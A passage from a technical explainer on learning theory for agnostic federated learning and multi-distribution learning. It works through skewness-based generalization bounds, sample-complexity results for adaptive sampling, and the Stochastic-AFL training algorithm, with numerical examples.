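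One dataset in the 2019 paper is Adult, census data used to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Mohri and colleagues split its 32,561 training examples into 413 people with a doctorate and 32,148 without. The skewness of this split follows from the formula, though the paper does not calculate it. For a population in which half the people have doctorates, the sum is 0.25/413 + 0.25/32,148 = 0.000613, so the effective sample size is about 1,630. The last column of the table gives the margin for one fixed model, with losses between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05.

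| Doctorate holders in the target population | Skewness | Effective sample size | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (as in the data) | 1.0 | 32,561 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 1.6 | about 20,200 | 0.009 |
| 25% | 5.5 | about 5,920 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 20.0 | about 1,630 | 0.030 |
| 100% | 78.8 | 413 | 0.060 |

Raising the share of doctorate holders from 1.3% to 10% has little effect, but raising it to 50% reduces the effective sample size by 95%. At 50%, almost all the uncertainty comes from the 413 doctorate holders. Doubling the number of people without doctorates would raise the effective sample size from 1,631 to 1,641, whereas adding another 413 doctorate holders would raise it to about 3,220. A developer who can choose where to collect more data should therefore start with the small domain.

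These figures are optimistic in two ways. The theorem assumes that the examples within a domain are independent, but 400 sentences by the same person are not. The margins also scale with $M$, so for cross-entropy with the earlier limit of 9.2, the margin for doctorate holders alone would be 0.55.

Over the full simplex, skewness is largest when all the weight is on the domain with the least data, where it equals $m/\min_k m_k$. For the Adult data, this is 32,561/413, or 78.8. The paper's first preprint omits the factor $m$, giving the formula as $\max_k 1/m_k$. That would make the skewness 0.0024, but skewness is never less than 1.

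The same formula shows why very small domains are a problem. Suppose 1,000 clients have 1,000 examples each. If every client is a domain, the full simplex has a skewness of 1,000, and the worst-case effective sample size is 1,000. Merging the clients into ten equal groups reduces the skewness to 10 and raises the effective sample size to 100,000, but the guarantee covers only the group averages.

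Skewness depends on all the weights, whereas an earlier bound by Liu, Zhou and Luo (2015), for a single known mixture, depends on √m times the largest value of $\lambda_k/m_k$. Mohri and colleagues compare the two using two domains, where the first has one example and a weight of 1/√m, and the second has the remaining examples and weight. With 10,000 examples in total, the first domain's weight is 0.01. The earlier quantity is then 1, which gives no guarantee, while $\sqrt{\text{skewness}/m}$ is 0.014.

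*Federated Learning with Relative Fairness* (2024) derives a bound of the same form from the maximum skewness of a different mixture set, whose size depends on a parameter φ. As φ increases, the skewness rises and the guarantee weakens.

### The VC-dimension version

Rademacher complexity is hard to calculate because it is an average over random samples and coin tosses. For losses with only two possible values, Mohri and colleagues bound it with the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the largest number of examples on which a family of two-valued functions can produce every possible pattern of values. Straight lines can separate three points in a plane in every possible way if the points are not all on one line, but they cannot do this for any four points, so linear classifiers in the plane have a VC dimension of 3.

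If the loss is always −1 or +1 and the family of losses has VC dimension $d$, then

$$\mathfrak{R}_{\mathbf m}(G,\Lambda) \le \sqrt{2\,\mathfrak{s}(\Lambda\,\|\,\bar m)\,\frac{d}{m}\,\ln\frac{em}{d}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. The proof has two ingredients. By Sauer's lemma, the family can produce at most $(em/d)^d$ patterns of losses on $m$ examples. With 1,000 examples and $d$ = 10, this is about 10²⁴, compared with 10³⁰¹ conceivable patterns. By Massart's lemma, the best match between $N$ patterns and random coin tosses is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ times the length of the longest pattern, treated as a vector. The length here is $\sqrt{\mathfrak{s}/m}$, because each example's loss carries a weight of $\lambda_k/m_k$. (The middle lines of the printed proof contain a stray division by $m$, but the result is right.)

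In both main terms of the theorem, skewness therefore replaces the $m$ of ordinary bounds with $m/\mathfrak{s}$, except in the logarithm.

The complexity term is usually the larger of the two. An error rate counts a mistake as 1 and a correct answer as 0, which halves the complexity, so this term adds $\sqrt{2\,\mathfrak{s}\,(d/m)\ln(em/d)}$ to the empirical error rate. For a family with $d$ = 10 and the Adult sample sizes, it is 0.075 for the pooled mixture and 0.66 for a population of doctorate holders only. At 0.66, the bound guarantees almost nothing, even for this very simple family of models. For a keyboard model, with a pseudo-dimension in the millions, even the bound for the pooled mixture is useless without a very large sample. The theorem is more informative about how the margin changes with the mixture than about its size.

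### Populations outside the set

For a population outside Λ, the bound includes the penalty described earlier, $M$ times the ℓ₁ distance to the nearest allowed mixture. The penalty has this form because changing an example's probability by some amount changes the expected loss by at most $M$ times that amount. More training data reduces the other terms but not this one. If losses are never negative, half the distance is enough, because any increase in probability comes with an equal decrease elsewhere.

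Widening the set of allowed mixtures reduces the distance from the actual mixture to the nearest allowed one but increases the skewness. Suppose a developer allows for up to 10% doctorate holders and the actual share is 30%. No example belongs to both domains, so the distance is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. For error rates, where $M$ = 1, the penalty is 0.4, or 0.2 in the tighter version of the bound.

If the developer had allowed for 30% from the start, there would be no penalty, but the effective sample size would have been about 4,290 instead of 20,200. With $d$ = 10, the complexity term would rise from 0.095 to 0.206 and the margin for a single model from 0.009 to 0.019, a total increase of about 0.12, and widening the set would give the better guarantee. With $d$ = 100, widening the set would add about 0.31, which is more than the tighter penalty. A developer with a flexible model and little data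 may therefore get a better guarantee from a narrow set, even if the population is likely to fall outside it.

### A second bound for the full simplex

By a standard estimate, the cover contains at most $(3/\epsilon)^p$ mixtures for $p$ domains, so the logarithm of its size can grow roughly in proportion to $p$. In an appendix, Mohri and colleagues give another bound for the full simplex that avoids the cover. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all models and all mixtures,

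$$L_\lambda(h) \le \hat L_\lambda(h) + \sum_{k=1}^p \lambda_k\left(2\,\mathfrak{R}^k_{m_k}(G) + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(p/\delta)}{2m_k}}\right)$$

where $\mathfrak{R}^k_{m_k}(G)$ is the ordinary Rademacher complexity on domain $k$ alone. The proof applies the standard bound to each domain with a failure probability of δ/p and then takes the weighted average. It needs only $p$ events to succeed, because the domain losses determine the loss on every mixture.

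However, averaging separate margins gives a looser bound than necessary for a balanced mixture, because sampling errors in different domains tend to cancel. Mohri and colleagues show that, apart from the logarithms, the first bound is never worse. The logarithm of the cover's size can reverse the comparison, and they write that it is not clear which bound is stronger in general.

A hypothetical case shows how each bound can be the tightest. It has 100 domains with 10,000 examples each, error rates as losses, $d$ = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001. The table gives the sum of all terms beyond the empirical loss, using the VC dimension to bound the complexities and the standard estimate for the size of the cover.

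| Target population | First bound | Second bound |
|---|---|---|
| All domains equally (the pooled mixture) | 0.037 | 0.145 |
| One domain only | 0.360 | 0.145 |

The first bound is about four times tighter for the pooled mixture, where it can combine a million examples. The second is 2.5 times tighter for a single domain, because the first is loosened by having to hold for a list of up to 3,000¹⁰⁰ mixtures. The second is therefore the better choice here for a developer worried only about the worst case over the full simplex, while the first suits a small set around the training shares. One can also prove each bound with failure probability δ/2 and use the smaller one for each mixture, which loosens them only slightly.

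Mohri and colleagues describe finding a bound that improves on both as an interesting open question. An ideal bound would depend on the skewness of the actual mixture, as the first does, and its logarithm would grow no faster than the second's ln $p$.

### Whether skewness is unavoidable

An upper bound that grows with skewness doesn't prove that skewed mixtures are harder to estimate, because the bound may be loose. In the first preprint, Mohri and colleagues wrote that skewness also appears in a lower bound and promised to include that result in the final version. The conference version contains only a remark that the variance of the loss depends on skewness, citing a 2010 theorem. That theorem comes from *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, which studies a learner who draws examples from one distribution and wants to know the loss on another. The learner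 multiplies each example's loss by its *importance weight*, which is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution.

For domains that do not overlap, the weight of an example in domain $k$ is the domain's target share divided by its training share. The variance of these weights is the chi-square divergence, or skewness minus 1. Cortes and colleagues show that if the weights are bounded, the sample is not too small and the family contains a model that is wrong on every example, then some model's weighted empirical loss misses its true loss by at least

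$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathfrak{s}-1}{4m}}$$

with at least some fixed probability, which is well under 1%. For a population of doctorate holders only, the formula gives 0.024.

This result does not fully answer the question for federated data, because it assumes that the learner draws all the examples from a single distribution. Under that assumption, the number of doctorate holders in the sample is random, so the weighted loss of the model that is always wrong varies with it. If the number of examples from each domain is fixed, as in the 2019 theorem, that model's weighted loss is always 1.

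Suppose a model's loss has the same variance $v$ in every domain. Its empirical loss on a mixture then has variance $\sum_k \lambda_k^2 v/m_k = v\,\mathfrak{s}/m$, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on skewness for such a model. For example, if a model is wrong on 20% of examples in each domain, $v$ is 0.16, and the standard deviation of its measured error rate is 0.002 for the pooled mixture and 0.020 for doctorate holders only.

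Importance weights can also do more damage than this example suggests. Cortes and colleagues tested a simple classification task in which the training and target data each formed two bell-shaped clusters, only one of which had the same center in both. When the training clusters were 75% as wide as the target clusters, the weighted method learned fairly quickly. At 30%, its error rate was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples, because a few examples far from the centers had enormous weights and dominated the rest. The average squared weight, which plays the role of skewness, is infinite when the training clusters are less than about 71% as wide as the target clusters. In the agnostic framework, it is infinite only if the mixture set includes a mixture that gives weight to a domain with no data.

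The largest weight is a poor measure of this danger. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* considers two normal distributions with equal variance whose means are 0.05 standard deviations apart. The weights are unbounded, but the average squared weight is only about 1.0025, so estimation is barely harder than with unweighted data.

A learner can sometimes do better with inexact weights than with exact ones. Cortes and colleagues sorted the examples into groups by weight and gave each example its group's average weight. The estimates became slightly biased but less noisy, and learning was faster than with the exact weights. In the same test, capping the largest weights, a common remedy, did not help, and capping the top 1% made the results worse. Agnostic training with a chi-square penalty similarly accepts some bias to reduce noise, since it keeps the adversary's mixture closer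 to the training shares than the true population may be.

### A bound for personalized models

*A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints* (August 2026) extends the theory to a system with no central server, where each client has its own model. It uses a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which applies to a probability distribution over models instead of a single trained model. The developer chooses a prior distribution $\Pi$ before seeing the data, and training produces a distribution $Q$. The KL divergence between them, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, replaces Rademacher complexity or VC dimension in the bound. A model with millions of parameters can therefore have a useful guarantee if $Q$ stays close to $\Pi$.

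The theorem has two cases. Both assume losses between 0 and 1, which for cross-entropy means capping the loss and dividing it by the cap. For the full simplex over $n$ clients, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected agnostic loss exceeds the expected empirical agnostic loss by at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi) + \ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{8\,m_{\min}}$$

where $m_{\min}$ is the smallest client's sample size and τ is a positive number that the developer fixes in advance. The price of protecting every client is only ln $n$, because the worst mixture always has all its weight on one client. The proof treats the identity of the worst client as an extra unknown with a uniform prior, and this adds ln $n$ to the KL divergence.

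For any other closed mixture set, the bound replaces $m_{\min}$ with the smallest effective sample size in the set, replaces ln $n$ with the logarithm of the size of a cover, and adds ε. Over the full simplex, the smallest effective sample size is $m_{\min}$, so the first case gives a better bound. The second case is useful for a narrower set that excludes the populations with the smallest effective samples.

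Each client's model can add to the KL divergence. With 100 clients, 10,000 examples per client and δ = 0.05, the best τ gives a margin of 0.030 if the total divergence is 10. If the clients' models are independent under both distributions and each contributes 10, the total is 1,000 and the margin is 0.22. A prior that links similar clients could reduce the total, but the paper leaves the choice of prior open.

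The 2026 theorem does not close the gap between the two 2019 bounds. Like them, it has a small logarithmic term for the full simplex and uses a cover for other sets of mixtures. It also applies the smallest effective sample size in the set to every mixture, so its guarantee for a population close to the pooled mixture is no better than for the most skewed one. The problem Mohri and colleagues posed in 2019 appears to remain open.

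## How much data is needed when the learner chooses where to sample

The bounds so far treat the number of examples from each domain as fixed. A developer who is still collecting data can choose which domain to sample next, and the Adult census example showed that this choice matters.

*Multi-distribution learning* is the theory of learners that make this choice as they go. The learner faces $k$ domains. At each step it picks one, using everything it has seen so far, and receives a new random example from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must end with a predictor $h$ that satisfies

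$$\max_i L_i(h) \le \min_{h'} \max_i L_i(h') + \varepsilon$$

where $h'$ ranges over a family of models. The *sample complexity* is the total number of examples the learner draws.

The left-hand side is the agnostic loss over the full simplex. The setup also covers narrower mixture sets if they have few extreme points. To sample from a forecast mixture, the learner picks a domain at random according to the forecast's weights and draws an example from it, so each forecast can be treated as a domain.

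Mohri and colleagues fix the sample sizes in advance, which Hanashiro and Jaillet (2023) study as a non-adaptive strategy in *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning*. This requires many samples because the developer does not know which domains will be hard. Learning one domain with a hypothesis family of VC dimension $d$ takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and any of the $k$ domains may need that many. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) note in *Open Problem* that a total of about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ is unavoidable when the samples are drawn beforehand.

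If $d$ = 1,000, $k$ = 20 and ε = 0.05, one domain needs 400,000 examples, and 20 domains with fixed budgets need 8,000,000. A learner who chooses where to sample needs about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$, or 408,000. These figures and the calculations below ignore constants and logarithms.

### When one model fits every domain

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, began with the easiest case, in which some model in the family makes no mistakes on any domain. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard name for guarantees like the one above.) A single domain then takes fewer examples to learn, about $d/\varepsilon$. One mistake proves that a model is not perfect, and a model with an error rate of 5% makes about one mistake in every 20 examples. By contrast, telling an error rate of 30% from one of 25% takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, or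 400 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

If each domain may have its own model, the method is short:

1. Train a model on an equal mix of the remaining domains until its average error is at most ε/2.
2. Test it on fresh examples from each of those domains.
3. Keep it for the domains where it passes, and start again with the others.

At least half the remaining domains pass in each round, because the average error would exceed ε/2 if more than half had an error above ε. Twenty domains therefore take at most five rounds. Each round uses about $d/\varepsilon$ examples for training and 1/ε per domain for testing, so the total grows as $(d+k)/\varepsilon$. In the example, $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ is 20,400, compared with 400,000 for learning each domain separately.

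Blum and colleagues measure the *overhead*, which is the total number of samples divided by the number one domain alone would need. Learning each domain separately has an overhead of $k$. They achieved about ln $k$ with a model for each domain and ln² $k$ with one model for all, or roughly 3 and 9 for 20 domains. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) and *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (2018) then reduced the overhead for a single model to ln $k$. Chen and colleagues also showed that no method can avoid this factor when $k$ is at most a fixed power of $d$.

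### When no model is perfect

In the general case, the learner does not know what error rate is good enough, and changing a shared model to lower error on one domain can raise it on another. Awasthi and colleagues identify these trade-offs as the main difficulty, since they needed only about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ samples when each domain could have its own model.

*On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) treated learning the shared model as the game between learner and adversary described earlier. Its method needed about $(\ln N + k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples for a finite list of $N$ models. For an infinite family, it first had to replace the family with a finite list, which took about $d/\varepsilon$ examples from every domain. Awasthi and colleagues avoided the list but drew new training data in every round of the game, which raised the number of examples to $d/\varepsilon^4$.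 They asked whether any method could match the known lower bound of $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, and Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently answered yes in December 2023. The last column of the table is an illustrative calculation for the sizes above.

| Method | Growth of the sample size | Example |
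|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal samples | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 8,000,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2 + dk/\varepsilon$ | 808,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | $d/\varepsilon^4 + k/\varepsilon^2$ | 160,008,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues; Peng | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 408,000 |

The $d/\varepsilon^4$ method is worse than fixed samples here. It overtakes them only when $k$ exceeds 1/ε², which is 400 domains at this accuracy.

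### How the adversary directs the sampling

Zhang and colleagues give the adversary a *multiplicative-weights* rule called Hedge. All domains start with the weight 1/$k$, and each round has four steps:

1. The learner checks whether it has enough stored examples for the current weights. If some domain's weight has at least doubled since the last check that led to new sampling, it draws more, so that each domain's store is proportional to the highest weight recorded for it.
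2. It trains a model to minimize the weighted loss on all the stored examples.
3. It measures the new model's loss on each domain with a few fresh examples.
4. The adversary multiplies each domain's weight by $e^{\eta \hat r_i}$, where $\hat r_i$ is the measured loss and η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

Suppose η = 0.05 and the models' loss stays at 0.5 on one of the 20 domains and at 0.1 on the rest. The hard domain's weight rises from 5% to 28% after 100 rounds and 74% after 200. In a real run, the models would fit that domain better as its weight rose, so its loss would fall and the weight would rise more slowly or stop rising.

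After about (ln $k$)/ε² rounds, the learner outputs all the models it has trained, with an instruction to pick one at random for each prediction. Two facts show that this is good enough. Let $V$ be the lowest worst-case loss that any single model can achieve. In each round, the learner responds to weights that are already fixed, so its loss on that mixture is at most about $V$. And the adversary does nearly as well over the whole run as if it had put all its weight on the hardest domain from the start, because a domain with persistently higher losses gains weight exponentially. For every domain $i$, therefore,

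$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_i(h_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{w_t}(h_t) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \;\le\; V + \varepsilon$$

where $h_t$ is the model and $w_t$ the weights in round $t$. The left-hand side is the expected loss of a randomly chosen model.

### Why the number of domains adds instead of multiplying

With $n_i$ stored examples from each domain $i$, a mixture with weights $w_i$ has an effective sample size of $1/\sum_i (w_i^2/n_i)$. If every $n_i$ is at least $w_i N$, the effective sample size is at least $N$, so $N$ examples divided in proportion to the weights are enough for one mixture. Zhang and colleagues show that an $N$ of about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for all models and mixtures at once, so the learner can reuse its stored examples.

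In the example, $N$ is 408,000 and each domain starts with 20,400 examples. When the hard domain reaches a weight of 74%, its stored sample grows to about 303,000 examples, while the other 19 domains stay at 20,400 each. The total is about 690,000. With a fixed sample size, the learner would have drawn 400,000 examples from every domain, including the easy ones.

The total would still approach $kN$ if each domain dominated the mixture in turn. The hardest part of the proof rules this out, mainly by using the fact that weights change slowly. A domain needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from a weight of 1/8 to 1/4, and at most eight domains can be above 1/8 at once. Since the game lasts only about (ln $k$)/ε² rounds, the number of domains that ever reach 1/4 is logarithmic. A more delicate argument shows that, up to logarithms, at most $2^j$ domains ever reach a weight of $2^{-j}$. The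 domains at each such level together add about 1 to the sum of highest weights, and there are only about log₂ $k$ levels.

Step 3 uses about $k$ fresh examples per round and $k/\varepsilon^2$ over the whole run. This is roughly the number needed to measure one error rate on each domain to within $\varepsilon$, and it does not depend on how flexible the models are.

Peng instead reduces the number of rounds in the game. That number grows with the square of the range of the losses, so he uses a coarse run of the same algorithm to keep each round's losses close to $V$. Doing this once reduces the data needed from order 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³. Repeating it gives exponents of about 2.67, 2.5 and 2.4, which approach 2. However, the method has to test the models in a very long list, and Zhang and colleagues point out that its computing time is exponential. Their own method needs only a routine that minimizes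 a weighted training loss.

Neither result gives a practical sample size. With the constants in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the stored dataset in the example would contain more than 10¹⁴ data points, and their bound also includes the eighth power of a logarithm. They chose these constants to make the proof work. The theorem establishes how the amount of data needed grows as domains are added.

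### Randomized and single predictors

In the example, the output is a random choice among roughly 1,200 models. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows how much weaker a guarantee for such a random choice is than one for a single model. Suppose there are 20 domains with one input each, and 20 models that are each wrong on a different domain's input and right on the rest. Choosing a model uniformly at random for each prediction gives an error rate of 5% on every domain, but a developer who draws one model and ships it to everybody will get every prediction wrong in one domain.

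Zhang and colleagues prove that, for some learning problems, any method that must output a single model from the family needs a sample that grows as $dk/\varepsilon^2$. In the example, $dk/\varepsilon^2$ is 8,000,000, compared with 408,000 before, so choosing where to sample no longer helps. The 8,000,000 only illustrates the growth rate. It is not a proven minimum for these sizes, because the theorem covers only ε below 0.01 and has a constant of 1/240,000.

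A single predictor that combines several models could escape this lower bound, but computing it can be hard. Larsen and colleagues start from a table of zeros and ones. Each row selects some inputs and defines two domains on them, one with all labels positive and one with all labels negative. Tossing a coin for each prediction gives an error rate of ½ on every domain. A fixed predictor can match this only if it answers "positive" on exactly half of the inputs that each row selects, and deciding whether such a predictor exists is NP-hard. An efficient general method for computing such predictors would therefore let randomized algorithms solve every problem in NP quickly, which theorists consider unlikely.

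The construction relies on domains that label the same input differently. If every input has the same label probabilities in all domains, Larsen and colleagues can turn the random choice among models into a single predictor using about $k/\varepsilon^2$ extra examples. They draw a model at random for each possible input and keep that choice. The errors average out unless a few inputs account for much of a domain, so the algorithm first samples each domain to find such inputs.

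The problem does not arise when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, because averaging the parameters of all the models gives one model whose loss on each domain is no higher than the expected loss of a model picked at random. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex in their parameters.

### The cost of noisy labels

Real labels usually fall between the perfect case, which needs $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ samples, and the general one. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study *bounded label noise*. Under this assumption, all the domains share one correct answer for each input, some model in the family always gives that answer, and the observed label is wrong with a probability below ½. The learner may output a different predictor for each domain. With a single domain and a constant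 noise rate, the number of samples needed still grows only as $1/\varepsilon$.

With several domains, the fast rate is lost. At a noise rate of 25%, any learner needs at least about

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + k \cdot \min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}, \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

examples. The second term is the cost of testing. A model may fail on any one of the domains, and noise hides the failure, because the learner has to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε. It can do this by counting mistakes, which takes 1/ε² examples, or by learning the domain from scratch, which takes $d/\varepsilon$. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that there is no cheaper way and that testing one domain does not help with the next.

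In the running example, the bound is 28,000, not far above the 20,400 for perfect labels. With 1,000 domains and ε = 0.01, however, it is about 10 million, compared with 200,000 for perfect labels. The bound also applies to a learner that must produce one shared predictor with the same accuracy, because that task is at least as hard as producing separate predictors.

The amount of data needed also depends on the target. If each predictor must come within ε of the best achievable error on its own domain, and the learner does not know that error, the lower bound gains another term of about $k\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$. This target resembles the worst-case regret discussed earlier, so fairness to domains that are naturally harder to predict requires more data.

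### What a federated server can control

All these results assume that the learner can obtain a fresh example from any domain on demand. Cross-silo projects come close to meeting this assumption, since the server can request more data from a particular institution. When a server trains on phones, any phone from the right domain will do. But the server has to identify the domain before it sends the invitation, a step that went wrong in the Gboard search-suggestion project, and suitable phones may be unavailable.

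The supply of examples is also limited. A domain with 413 people cannot provide 400,000 examples, and once a learner has used all of a domain's examples, the fixed-sample bounds apply again. If the data already exist on the clients, ignoring part of them does not improve accuracy, so choosing where to sample mainly saves computation and communication. It saves data only when the developer is still recruiting clients or paying for labels. The savings in communication are uncertain because the theory measures the number of examples, not messages. *Communication-Aware Collaborative Learning* (2020) found no earlier work on the communication cost of collaborative PAC learning.

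Another obstacle is that Zhang and colleagues' method reuses its stored examples in every round, which FedAvg cannot do when most phones take part only once. Google's newer system of encrypted uploads fits this theory better.

Rounds of sampling also take time, because the server must see the results of one before it plans the next. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, ask how many are necessary. When a perfect model exists, the best sample size with $r$ rounds is about $d\,k^{c/r}/\varepsilon$, where $c$ is between 1 and 2. Their lower bound uses domains of unequal difficulty. With $k$ = 100 and $d$ = 1,000, there would be one domain that takes about 1,000 examples to learn, ten that take 100 and 89 that take 10. A learner does not know which is which, and its total depends on the number of rounds:

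- With three rounds, it draws 10 examples from every domain, then 100 from each of the 11 it has not yet learned, then 1,000 from the last. The total is 3,100.
- With two rounds, it has to skip a step. Drawing 100 from every domain and then 1,000 from the last costs 11,000.
- With one round, it must draw 1,000 from every domain, or 100,000 in all.

When no model is perfect, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao's LazyHedge algorithm keeps the sample size near $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ with about $\sqrt{k}$ rounds of sampling. It draws more examples than the current weights require and samples again only when the weights move to a mixture that the stored examples cannot estimate accurately. For 20 domains, $\sqrt{k}$ is between 4 and 5, compared with 1,200 rounds if the learner sampled every time the weights changed. A federated system would still have to fit a model for each update of the weights. It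 is not known whether a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically could suffice, but they show that methods of this type cannot achieve it at high accuracy.

The number of available clients also changes from hour to hour. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, allow for this in an algorithm for convex losses, and give varying bandwidth in mobile federated learning as an example. In each round the learner finds out how many domains it can query, from one to all $k$. It chooses one according to the current weights and the others at random, so that it also notices domains whose loss has risen unseen. After $t$ rounds with $r_1, \dots, r_t$ queries, the error is at most about

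$$\frac{1}{t}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \frac{k \ln k}{r_j}}$$

Uneven availability therefore raises the bound, but not by much. If a server could query 16 domains in half the rounds and 4 in the other half, the same fourfold swing as in Google's system, the bound would be 25% higher than if it could query 10 in every round. The algorithm still assumes that the learner can choose which domains to query, but when the clients are phones, a whole region may be unavailable at a given hour.

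Labels are scarce in some cross-silo projects. A keyboard gets free labels because the user types the next word, but a hospital may need a specialist to read each scan. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) studies how many labels a learner needs when it can see unlimited unlabeled examples. The paper's learner requests labels only for inputs on which the remaining good models disagree. The number of labels saved depends on the *disagreement coefficient* θ, which is small when models that are nearly as good as the best one differ on few inputs. If the best model has a worst-domain error of 10% and θ is 2, the running example takes about 15,000 labels, compared with 61,000 when the learner labels every example it draws. About 800 of the 15,000 are unavoidable for any learner that outputs a single model from the family, and this number grows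 in proportion to the number of domains.

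## Training algorithms

The multi-distribution learners above fit a model to all their stored examples each time the mixture weights change. In federated learning the examples stay with the clients, so the algorithms update the model and the weights together in small steps. Mohri and colleagues proposed one such algorithm, Stochastic-AFL (for agnostic federated learning), along with the framework.

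### Stochastic-AFL

Training starts from any allowed model parameters $w$ and mixture weights λ, and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate two gradients of the weighted loss $L(w,\lambda) = \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(w)$ from a few random examples. One gives the change in the loss for a small change in each model parameter. The other does the same for each mixture weight, and is simply the list of domain losses, because $\lambda_k$ multiplies $L_k$.
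2. Move the model a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Move the weights a small step in the direction that raises it.
4. If the model or the weights have left their allowed set, replace them with the nearest point inside it. This is called *projection*.

With step sizes $\gamma_w$ and $\gamma_\lambda$ and estimated gradients $\delta_w$ and $\delta_\lambda$, one pass is

$$w_t = \mathrm{Proj}_W\big(w_{t-1} - \gamma_w \delta_w\big), \qquad \lambda_t = \mathrm{Proj}_\Lambda\big(\lambda_{t-1} + \gamma_\lambda \delta_\lambda\big)$$

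Suppose two domains have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 1.0 and 2.0, and $\gamma_\lambda$ is 0.1. The ascent step gives 0.6 and 0.7, which sum to 1.3. Projection onto the simplex subtracts 0.15 from each, leaving 0.45 and 0.55, so the update depends only on the difference between the losses. A fast method exists for projecting onto the full simplex. For other mixture sets, each projection requires solving a small optimization problem.

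After $T$ steps the algorithm outputs the average of all the models and the average of all the weights, because the latest values may never settle. In the earlier game, model A fails on one domain and model B on the other. If the learner leans towards A, the weight shifts to the domain where A fails, so the learner moves towards B and the weight shifts back. The model and the weights circle the equilibrium, while their averages stay close to it. Mohri and colleagues also describe an "optimistic" variant, which uses twice the latest gradient minus the previous one and outputs the final model, but their proof does not cover it.

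For the averaged model $w^A$, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} L(w^A,\lambda)\Big] - \min_w \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} L(w,\lambda) \;\le\; \frac{3}{\sqrt T}\Big(R_\Lambda\sqrt{G_\lambda^2+\sigma_\lambda^2} + R_W\sqrt{G_w^2+\sigma_w^2}\Big)$$

where $R$ is the greatest length of any allowed vector of parameters or weights, $G$ is the greatest length of a gradient and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its estimate. The theorem requires a convex loss and finite values for all six constants. It covers the loss on the training data, so the generalization margin comes on top. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. (The printed proof bounds the sum of the estimation errors by the sum of their lengths, which would grow with $T$. The result holds because errors from different steps partly cancel, so their sum grows only with √T.)

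### Sampling the gradients

To estimate the gradient for λ, the algorithm picks one of the $p$ domains at random, measures the loss on one of its examples and multiplies it by $p$. The result is that domain's entry in the estimate, and all other entries are zero. The estimate is unbiased, but its variance can be up to $p^2M^2$ if losses never exceed $M$. Measuring the loss on one example from every domain reduces this bound to $pM^2$.

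With 20 domains, losses between 0 and 1, and λ ranging over the full simplex, the λ term of the bound falls to 0.05 after about 1.5 million steps if each step measures one domain, and after 144,000 steps if each step measures all 20.

For the model's gradient, Mohri and colleagues compare two methods. The *PerDomain* method takes one example from every domain and adds up the gradients, multiplied by the domain weights. The *Weighted* method draws one domain with the probabilities λ and uses one example from it. Weighted is noisier because the choice of domain is random, but it needs only one gradient calculation where PerDomain needs $p$. A fair comparison therefore averages $p$ Weighted estimates:

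| Method | Gradient calculations | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| PerDomain | $p$ | at most $\sigma_I^2\sum_k\lambda_k^2$ |
| Weighted, $p$ copies | $p$ | at most $(\sigma_I^2+\sigma_O^2)/p$ |

Here $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance of the gradient within a domain and $\sigma_O^2$ is the variance between domains. Suppose there are 20 domains, $\sigma_I^2$ is 1 and $\sigma_O^2$ is 0.5. If all the weights are equal, the variance is at most 0.05 for PerDomain and at most 0.075 for Weighted. If one domain has a weight of 0.81 and the others 0.01 each, the bound for PerDomain rises to 0.66, because 19 of its 20 examples get little weight, while the bound for Weighted is still 0.075. Agnostic training tends to concentrate the weight on a few hard domains, so Weighted can become the better choice as training goes on.

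### Why it is too slow for phones

Every step needs gradients and losses for the latest model, so it requires a round of communication. Ro and colleagues estimate that a straightforward implementation would take a few hundred thousand rounds. At the pace of the Gboard next-word model mentioned earlier, 300,000 rounds would take 500 days. Clients would also have to tell the server which domain they belong to, which can be sensitive.

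### AgnosticFedAvg

Ro and colleagues' algorithm, AgnosticFedAvg, keeps the local training of FedAvg and updates λ once per round:

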